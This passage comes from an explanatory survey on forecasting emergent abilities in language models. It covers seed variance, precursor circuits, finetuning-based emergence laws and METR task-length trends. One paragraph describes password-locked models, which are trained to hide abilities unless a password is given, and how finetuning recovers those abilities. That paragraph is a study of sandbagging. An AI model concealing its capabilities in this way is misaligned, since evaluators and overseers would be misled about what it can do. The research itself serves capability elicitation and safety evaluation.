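Public checkpoints of models that Howe did not train show the same order of events. At 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia models already had clear previous-token heads but almost no ability to copy. OLMo 2 had these heads but no copying ability at 1 billion tokens, and it could copy by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. Its predecessor, OLMo, had the heads at 8 billion tokens, and its copying ability had crossed the threshold by 12 billion.

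These checkpoints confirm the order but are too far apart to test the multiplier. They also can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because the jump appears at the same checkpoint in all five Pythia sets. The circuit can also partly disappear after it forms. In the smallest Pythia model, the best prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

Howe's calibrated forecasts cover one ability, in two-layer models trained on invented languages. One researcher did the work on a single consumer graphics card and kept the advance registrations in a public code repository, not with a third party. An advantage of the method is that others can repeat the tests cheaply on similar hardware, but models this small are far from frontier scale.

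The main obstacle to wider use is that the method requires knowing the precursor in advance. Researchers had analyzed induction heads in small models before anyone tried to forecast them, but for most abilities that developers worry about, nobody has identified a circuit, let alone the part that forms first. With the harder language, a forecaster must also know what else the precursor is useful for.

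Developers could adopt the blocked runs sooner. Howe argues that removing the data an ability depends on is possible in principle at any scale, and a company could do it with small models to find out which of its warning signs appear even when the ability can't form. The company would still need several comparable runs to set the multiplier's interval, but it usually trains its largest model only once. Even a good precursor gives no information before it appears, so until then Howe's method cannot predict which of 30 identically configured runs will be early and which late.

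## Why identical training runs differ in what they learn

All 30 of Howe's original runs eventually learned to copy, so their seeds affected only the timing. For some abilities, the seed also determines whether a run succeeds. Near the point of emergence, models with the same size, training text and settings can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it. This limits both approaches to forecasting, because a curve fitted to one run per size and a derivation from the architecture and data each predict a single outcome for models that differ only in their seed.

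### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model counts from one given number to another, so "5, 9" should produce "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. In the second, the model adds two long numbers and writes the answer's digits in reverse order, with labels that help it line the digits up. It trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and was tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers used 250 random seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition.

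At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. Zhao and colleagues then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one model per size. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the one closest to linear, although both used the same data and settings.

The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so seed 93's curve does not mean that the seed is prone to emergence. Each curve is a series of separate draws. It jumps where one model comes from the low cluster and the next comes from the high one, and looks smooth where neighboring models come from the same cluster.

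On addition, the most common score across runs jumped at a particular model size, while the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The most common score has to jump once successful runs outnumber failed ones. If failed runs score 5 percent and successful runs score 90 percent, it goes from 5 to 90 percent even when the success rate has risen only from 45 to 55 percent.

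The change from two layers to three was sudden. Every two-layer run failed the addition test, but a cluster of very successful runs appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so deriving the number of layers a task requires would predict only the size at which some runs start to succeed.

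A developer who trains one model per size will probably miss the early successes. If 5 percent of runs succeed, the developer needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the researchers widened the network, much like the U-shaped curves from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The dip came from a fall in the share of successful runs, defined here as those above 50 percent accuracy. Among successful runs, accuracy kept rising with width. Success rates can therefore reverse too, so extrapolating them is not always safe.

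Exact-match scoring can create jumps, so it might also create the two clusters. To test this, Zhao and colleagues recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token in a sequence, and averaged this over the test. The scores often still formed two clusters, so exact-match scoring cannot be the only cause. However, this measure is also severe, because one bad token gives an otherwise good sequence a low score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the version of the study published at ICML in 2026, reports that the findings also hold for measures based on loss.

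### Resetting part of a language model

Hundreds of full pretraining runs would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran a cheaper test on a real language model. They took a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random weights, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They repeated this with new random weights 20 times for each mixture in the first version of the study and 80 times in the revision.

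The intact model scored 39.5 percent on MMLU, and the reset removed that ability. In the first version's runs, the outcome depended on the share of practice questions:

- With 5 percent, most runs scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they did not reply with a valid option.
- With 10 percent, the runs split. Some still failed to give valid options, and the others scored 25 percent or more.
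- With more than 20 percent, every run beat guessing.

Much of the gap between the clusters therefore comes from the answer format. A model that picks a valid letter at random is already in the upper cluster. The letter format also made scores jump in the model-ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues.

With 10 percent practice questions, every run of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat guessing. For the same model with far fewer practice questions, the study's first version describes a gradual transition, where the model in some runs gave valid options on only part of the test, but the revision reports two clusters again.

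The experiment shows that random weights near the output can determine whether a model regains an ability. It can't show how often full pretraining would produce that ability, because all 80 runs took their other layers from the same pretrained model. Those layers already contained the relevant knowledge, and any luck in how they formed was the same for every run. Luck could matter more in full pretraining because every layer starts out random, or less because the model has far more text and time to recover from a bad start.

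For the revision, Zhao and colleagues also trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does". A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would produce a question beginning with "Doesn't". All the training questions fit both rules, so a model can learn either one and score almost perfectly on similar sentences. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, a model that learned the correct rule scores about 100 percent, and one that learned the wrong rule scores about zero.

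This is the clearest example of why identical training runs can produce very different models. Two solutions fit the training data, and which one a model learns depends on chance. Measuring loss on more text of the same kind would not show which one it had learned.

### Random timing in fully trained models

For ordinary text, the best evidence comes from fully trained Pythia models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used short prompts to find when abilities emerged in these runs.

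One prompt gave the model a string of numbers, then repeated the string without its last number, which the model had to supply. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, and the only failures were at smaller sizes. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent. A harder prompt required the model to work out which of two people, John or Mary, was receiving something. Most runs at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) never learned to do this.

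The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring can't have caused these jumps.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences to the starting weights, but each seed also changed the order of the training text, so either could be the cause. They also mostly tested each ability with a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for copying, the same model began to answer them correctly at different steps, so the step at which it seems to have learned to copy depends partly on the prompt.

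### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

To find out what had changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded how each attention head distributed its attention over the tokens. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, making one head at a time use its distribution from the later checkpoint and changing nothing else. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

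Substituting the distributions of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the ability, but no single head was enough. On the number string, for example, the model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. Pairs of copying prompts shared an average of 23 percent of the heads they used, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random.

So the earlier model could already do most of the remaining computation but was attending to the wrong tokens. This is good causal evidence about the final stage of learning but weaker evidence about earlier stages, because the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart and the rest of the circuit may have taken much longer to form. The method also needs the later checkpoint, so unlike Howe's precursor alarm, it can't give advance warning.

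### What makes an attention pattern hard to find

Nobody can list the correct attention patterns for natural text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task where they could. In the linear-map task, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits. For example, output bit 1 might depend on input bits 2, 5 and 11. These choices stay fixed throughout a run, and the model has to learn them. Once a head attends to the right three bits, taking the parity is comparatively easy.

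The training loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. During one step, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly focused on the right inputs for a single output bit. Runs with other seeds learned the output bits in a different order and at different times.

Baherwani and colleagues then varied the length of the row and the number of bits each output depended on. With rows of 8 bits, a one-layer transformer could learn every version. With 16 bits, it did worst when each output depended on about half of the row. With 32 bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

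The number of possible patterns probably explains part of this. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. "Sparse" is a slightly misleading name for the difficulty, because the sparsest patterns were among the easiest for a given length. The hard part was selecting the right subset from many candidates.

A second task isolated the effect of context length. Each cell's value depended on its own value and its two neighbors' values in the previous row, as in a cellular automaton. The model always had to find three adjacent cells, but this was harder in longer rows. The initial plateau lengthened as rows grew, and with rows of 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps.

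When the researchers nudged every head toward the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at any length. The same intervention worked on the linear map. When outputs depended on eight of 16 bits, a model without the intervention had barely improved after 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished learning in under 1,000.

According to Zucchet and colleagues, such plateaus end suddenly because learning to attend to the relevant token and learning what to do with it speed each other up. The two-parameter model of Nam and colleagues has the same kind of feedback.

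That kind of growth also makes timing sensitive to small differences at the start. In the parity formula of Nam and colleagues, a skill that starts at a ten-thousandth of its full strength takes a third longer to reach half strength than one that starts at a thousandth. If training ends before the slower skill develops, the run counts as a failure. This may explain why some of the Pythia models never learned, but it fits the counting and addition failures less well, because Zhao and colleagues trained those models until they had converged on the training lengths.

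### Why larger models might be luckier

In both of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, adding attention heads reduced the final loss. They suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that one successful head is enough and that each has a 3 percent chance of success. A model with 8 heads then succeeds 22 percent of the time, one with 16 heads 39 percent, one with 32 heads 62 percent and one with 64 heads 86 percent. The probability rises gradually, with no special threshold, but the typical run fails with 16 heads and succeeds with 32.

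*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) found a similar effect of width in small networks. With some amounts of data, widening the network raised the share of successful runs from 0 to 100 percent.

The counting task does not fit this account. When Zhao and colleagues widened those networks by adding heads, success became rarer over part of the range. Perhaps extra heads also improve the chances of finding a rival solution that works only on short sequences. Extra layers helped on addition, but on the linear map they either made no difference or made learning much worse. A forecaster therefore can't assume that every way of adding parameters raises the success rate.

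### Stable averages over unstable abilities

Despite the role of luck, developers can mostly compare models' average benchmark scores using one run each. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 Pythia runs, both of them 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in training loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model.

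In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, 0.4 on GSM8K and 1.1 on HumanEval.

These results are compatible with large differences in individual abilities, because averages hide such differences. In the loss forecasts of Gadre and colleagues, for example, errors on separate tasks canceled out. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers from models trained with different seeds, question by question, on two science tests. The total scores were similar, but agreement between the answers was only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

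The timing of the tests also matters, because seeds should differ most while an ability is emerging, and most of these benchmarks were not at that stage. In Madaan and colleagues' ten runs, scores on the letter format of MMLU were still at chance when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and on a continuous measure. They trained only one such model, so nobody knows whether the jump would have come much earlier or later with another seed.

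Loss can also fall steadily while models' predictions diverge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of Pythia models trained from five seeds at each size. The models became very similar by step 256, when they were mainly reproducing overall word frequencies. They then diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. Predictions of rare words ended up less alike than they had been before training. The timing of the divergence suggests that seeds may differ in how they learn to attend to earlier text, although the study did not test that cause.

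Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict which runs would go wrong. They summarized each run as a sequence of stages, based on statistics of its weights. Stages learned from models with 31 to 160 million parameters explained more than 90 percent of the differences in final score among the 410-million-parameter runs. But most of those differences came from the two outliers, and the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point stopping a bad run would save little compute.

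### Forecasting a chance of success

Suppose 30 percent of runs acquire an ability at one model size and 80 percent at the next. Someone who trains a single model at each size could find the ability in both models, in neither, only in the larger, or only in the smaller.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 56% | A jump |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% | No change, ability already present |
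| Fails | Fails | 14% | No change, ability absent |
| Succeeds | Fails | 6% | A reversal |

All four results come from the same underlying improvement. Even a forecaster who knows the success rates exactly will be wrong one time in five if they predict that the larger model "will have the ability", so it is more accurate to forecast an 80 percent chance that it will.

Small models take little compute to train, so a forecaster could train many at each of several small sizes and extrapolate the success rates. These rates change more gradually with size than the score of a single run does, at least once some runs succeed. Ten runs per size would be too few. If three of ten succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and narrowing it to 10 percentage points either side takes about 80 runs. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues tried to forecast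 a larger model's success rate this way.

A laboratory that trains one very large model can hardly check such a forecast. If the forecast gave the model an 80 percent chance of having the ability and the model lacks it, the forecaster may have been wrong or the run unlucky. The failure is some evidence for a rival forecast of 40 percent, because failure is three times as likely if the rival forecast is right, but it is not conclusive.

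The laboratory could instead register probabilities for many abilities in the same run, then check whether about 80 percent of those given an 80 percent chance appeared. That would test the forecaster's calibration, but the outcomes would not be independent. Several abilities may rely on the same attention heads, and a loss spike could damage many of them together, so fifty forecasts about one run provide much less evidence than one forecast for each of fifty runs.

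## Forecasting emergence by finetuning weaker models

Extrapolating success rates from small models works only if some of those models succeed. When every available model scores at chance, a forecaster can instead alter the models slightly and see how their scores change. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned weak models on a task and measured how much finetuning it took to raise their scores above chance.

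Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public family of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Finetuning on MMLU or GSM8K moved the point of emergence to weaker models, those with higher pretraining loss, and more finetuning examples moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same loss gained about equally from finetuning. Snell and colleagues therefore measured a model's strength by its loss, as Du and colleagues had in their work on loss thresholds.

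*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found the same shift in models from many developers. Without finetuning, MMLU accuracy rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of pretraining compute. Finetuning on 6,400 examples lowered this to 5.6 × 10²¹, and finetuning on 64,000 lowered it to 5.6 × 10²⁰, 23 times less than without finetuning. The examples came from multiple-choice tests other than MMLU. This is good independent evidence for the shift, but the paper measured each point directly and did not forecast one from the others.

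### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues turned the shift into a forecast in four steps:

1. Take several checkpoints that score at chance, and finetune copies of each on different amounts of task data.
2. Model the score as a flat line that bends upward at the point of emergence.
3. Model how that point moves with the number of finetuning examples.
4. Extend this second curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

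The formula for the second step is

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at the point of emergence, B is the score before emergence and A is the steepness of the rise after it. For the third step, with D finetuning examples,

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

Snell and colleagues call this an emergence law. They fit A, B, k, α and C together to all the finetuning results, giving more weight to the smaller datasets because they are closest to the few-shot case. An optional extra term accounts for gains that need no real ability, such as the 2.6 percent a model can score on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

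In a simplified fit with invented numbers, three checkpoints take a four-option test, and accuracy rises by 10 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls below E.

| Checkpoint's pretraining loss | 5 examples in prompt | 500 finetuning examples | 2,000 finetuning examples | 8,000 finetuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 25% | 25% | 31% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 37% | 51% | 65% |
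| Point of emergence, E | unknown | 2.12 | 2.26 | 2.40 |

With 500 examples, the strongest checkpoint scores 12 points above chance, which puts E at 2.0 + 0.12 = 2.12. The three known values of E fit 0.1 × ln D + 1.5. Setting D to 5 gives E = 1.66, so the forecast is that models will start to do the task from a prompt alone once their loss falls to that value. A scaling law then gives the model size and amount of data needed to reach that loss.

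The extrapolation is long, from 500 examples to 5, and the result depends heavily on α. The example above uses α = 1. With α = 2, the curve 0.0066 × (ln D)² + 1.867 fits almost as well, giving 2.12, 2.25 and 2.40 at the three measured points, but it puts the few-shot point at 1.88 instead of 1.66.

To estimate this uncertainty, Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of constants, favoring those that fit the data well. Each set gives a value for the few-shot point, and the middle 90 percent of these values form the interval. The sampler was unstable until they adjusted how strongly it favors good fits, so the width of the interval depends partly on that setting.

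### Tests on four known thresholds

The main tests used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a benchmark for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion-parameter model was at or very near chance on all four even at the end of training, while the two larger models passed the point of emergence. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to the small model's checkpoints and compared its forecasts with the larger models' results. The larger models already existed, so all four forecasts were of known events.

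| Test | Predicted loss at emergence | 90% interval | Actual loss at emergence | Longest lead, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual point, which was the study's standard for success. That standard is lenient. The four actual points are so close together that guessing 1.9 nats for every test would also have met it, though nobody could have known to guess 1.9 in advance. A difference of 0.1 nats can also represent a lot of compute. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the 34-billion-parameter model is 0.1 nats from the 13-billion-parameter one and used about 2.6 times as much compute.

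The intervals look too narrow. The actual point fell outside the interval on MMLU and CoLA, and a second method of estimating uncertainty missed on the same two tests.

Snell and colleagues refitted the law without the latest checkpoints to find out how early it could have worked. The last column of the table compares the compute behind the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model past the point of emergence. On GSM8K, a forecast made with slightly more compute than the earliest success narrowly failed. On CommonsenseQA, dropping only the final checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The choice of finetuning examples mattered too. Snell and colleagues normally used two random samples of each size. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the first set of samples gave an error of 0.035 nats, while leaving out the second gave an error of 1.557.

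They acknowledge that their forecasts cover only a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the 1,000-fold increase in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, though OpenAI's small models already performed above chance.

The four tests are also weak evidence for the exact formula, because Snell and colleagues compared several versions on these same tests, and the one with log D generally did best. The tests don't measure false alarms either, since the ability emerged in every case. The law always gives some value for E, so the only way it can predict that an ability will never appear is by giving a value below the lowest loss the model family can reach.

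### A comparison of corpora and a forecast for LLaMA 2

Snell and colleagues suggested two uses for the law. The first is to compare training corpora without training large models on each. They tried this in another back-test on existing models, the two versions of OpenLLaMA. The second version was trained on a different mixture of text that includes more program code. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that the second version would start to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.311 and the first at 2.254, with both losses measured on the web corpus C4. The actual values were 2.318 and 2.226, so the predicted order was correct.

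They inferred from the earlier emergence that the second corpus was better. That inference is less certain than the forecast, because Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the validation text can reverse such comparisons. The two versions also use different tokenizers, which can change the loss per token.

The second use is to forecast an ability that no model in a family has. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Finetuning again moved the point of emergence toward weaker models. The law predicted that the few-shot ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The second method of estimating uncertainty gave an interval of 225 to 830 billion.

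This was the study's only forecast of a future event, and nobody has been able to check it. A fair test would require a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2. But Meta chose a new data mixture for Llama 3, with extensive testing on benchmarks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note. Even the wider interval leaves out some uncertainty, because Snell and colleagues converted loss into model size by fitting a curve with three constants to four losses read off a published graph, then calculated the intervals as if that curve were exact.

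### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The method combines an experiment on the network with a fitted curve. Finetuning tests how close pretraining has brought a model to an ability, which few-shot scores can't show while they are at chance. This makes the method closer to a mechanistic approach than extrapolating benchmark scores is. But no theory of the network predicts the values of k and α or explains why the point of emergence should follow a power of log D.

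Other evidence suggests that models that score at chance contain useful information. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that on two tests, the predictions of small models that did no better than guessing still correlated strongly with those of large models.

Snell and colleagues do not know why finetuning moves the point of emergence. Finetuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would cause. It could also teach the task from scratch, in which case the results would show how quickly the model learns from examples, and this might have little to do with when pretraining alone would produce the ability.

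They also tried other ways to shift the point of emergence on MMLU. Putting five examples in the prompt instead of none had no meaningful effect, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial inputs and leaves the model's weights alone. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, moved the point about as far as full finetuning, even in its smallest form. So shifting the point may require changing the weights, though a simple change can be enough.

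To help distinguish revealing an ability from teaching it, Donoway, Joren and colleagues later defined a measure of how much usable information a model absorbs from its finetuning data, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). For each example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length. If a model's average loss falls from 2 to 0.5, the sum is small when the fall takes only a few examples and large when it takes thousands.

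*Bits That Count* applied the measure to language models and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard. Sometimes a single example was enough to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half the improvement from full finetuning. Snell and colleagues' most informative datasets often had a few hundred examples, which could be enough either to bring out an existing ability or to teach a new one. A forecaster could calculate the excess description length of each finetuning run and trust the extrapolation less when the model seems to be learning the task from scratch.

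On MMLU, finetuning probably teaches models the answer format, among other things. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models released after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on average than older models trained with the same compute. The advantage nearly vanished when they scored each answer as a continuation of the question instead of asking for a letter. Forecasting the usual MMLU score therefore partly means forecasting when models will learn to handle multiple-choice questions.

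### Missing data and changed training

The method needs good examples of the task, and these may be hardest to get for the abilities that matter most. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Finetuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities without the password. But they warn that finetuning may be unreliable when no such demonstrations exist, for instance when a model is better at a task than any human who could demonstrate it. For a dangerous ability, collecting the examples could itself be hazardous.

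Snell and colleagues also point out that agents may need to combine many skills, and finetuning on a limited dataset might not improve all of them. A weak response to finetuning would then make the ability look further off than it is.

The forecast also assumes that future models will be trained similarly. The post-2023 models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study show how this assumption can fail. On GSM8K they led the older models by 19 points at equal compute, but the gap shrank to half a point once all the models were finetuned in the same way. The newer models probably led because developers had begun to include more material resembling the tests in pretraining. A few-shot forecast fitted to the older models would have predicted that the newer ones would improve later than they did. Differences in the data can also have abrupt effects. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*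 describes experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models learned almost nothing from a set of invented biographies until the biographies made up a critical share of the training text, even when each fact appeared thousands of times.

Loss may not capture everything that matters about a model. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, note that it is unclear how well pretraining loss predicts finetuned performance among models of the same size. Snell and colleagues' models differed mainly in size and amount of training, so their tests provide little evidence about other architectures or training methods.

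Developers also train most models further before release, which can bring out an ability that the pretrained model does not show when prompted. The law's few-shot forecast could then place emergence later than it occurs in the released model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest forecasting the finetuned score instead when there is enough task data. After finetuning on 64,000 examples, a straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 95 percent of the variation in MMLU accuracy, up from 63 percent without finetuning. Forecasting the finetuned score may also be more relevant for a dangerous ability, since people with access to a model's weights can finetune it themselves.

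### Successors on software and tool use

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extended the emergence law to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B raised success rates from about 5 percent to as much as 44 percent, and the fitted laws explained 95 and 99 percent of the variation in the two models' results. This close fit does not establish that the law would predict a larger model's performance, and a model that solves 5 percent of the problems is already performing above chance.

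Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, predicted tool use without finetuning the early checkpoints. From 42 benchmarks, they selected those on which scores tracked tool use across existing models and responded more to changes in training data than to random variation between runs. They then used early scores on these benchmarks to predict how models would rank in tool use at the end of training. This ranking helps a developer choose between training recipes, but it doesn't predict the date or loss at which tool use will appear.

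The hinted scaling laws of van Adrichem and colleagues are closer to Snell and colleagues' idea, but the model gets hints while answering and its weights don't change. The hinted laws' thousandfold lead on GSM8K was far larger than the emergence law's, although the two studies used different models and standards of success.

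## The length of tasks that AI agents can complete

The emergence law estimates how low a model's loss must fall before it gains an ability. To predict when that will happen, forecasters most often extend a trend from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Agents are language models that use tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes at a stated rate, usually half the time.

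Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 predicted one planned model's score from its compute, whereas METR's trend tracks the best agents from any developer by release date. METR's trend therefore also reflects changes in budgets, chips and training methods.

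### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

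$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

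An agent often either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The horizon can still rise smoothly, much as many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Neither smooth curve shows which particular abilities a model will gain, so a forecast that agents will reach a 24-hour horizon doesn't show which day-long tasks they will be able to do.

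### Doubling times since 2025

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time was shorter for models released since 2024, but there were few of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

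| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 to March 2025 | 118 days | 8.5 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 11 times |
| Latest report, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

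METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped trend over time, because growth has not slowed and forecasters can't estimate the ceiling of such a curve from its early part. Forecasters of benchmark scores have a similar problem when scores are still flat, because they can't estimate from those scores where the rise will begin.

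### How uncertain the horizons are

The rate of growth is known more precisely than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time.

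The slope depends on which tasks METR uses, as the drop from 165 to 131 days shows. With the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks for lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It also found that reasonable alternatives to its S-shaped curve lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

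Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from the data. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent that improved steadily would appear to improve faster while its horizon crossed that range. This can't explain the fast growth since August 2025, though, because the best 50 percent horizons were already above 90 minutes by then.

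In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty only from which models passed it, then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours. They found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every six months. This supports exponential growth, but the check is only partly independent because the conversion relies on METR's tasks.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

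On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median prediction of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model measured by then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low.

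The long-run doubling time of seven months gives, for the 13 months from the model's release to the end of 2026,

$$5\times 2^{13/7}\approx 18\text{ hours}$$

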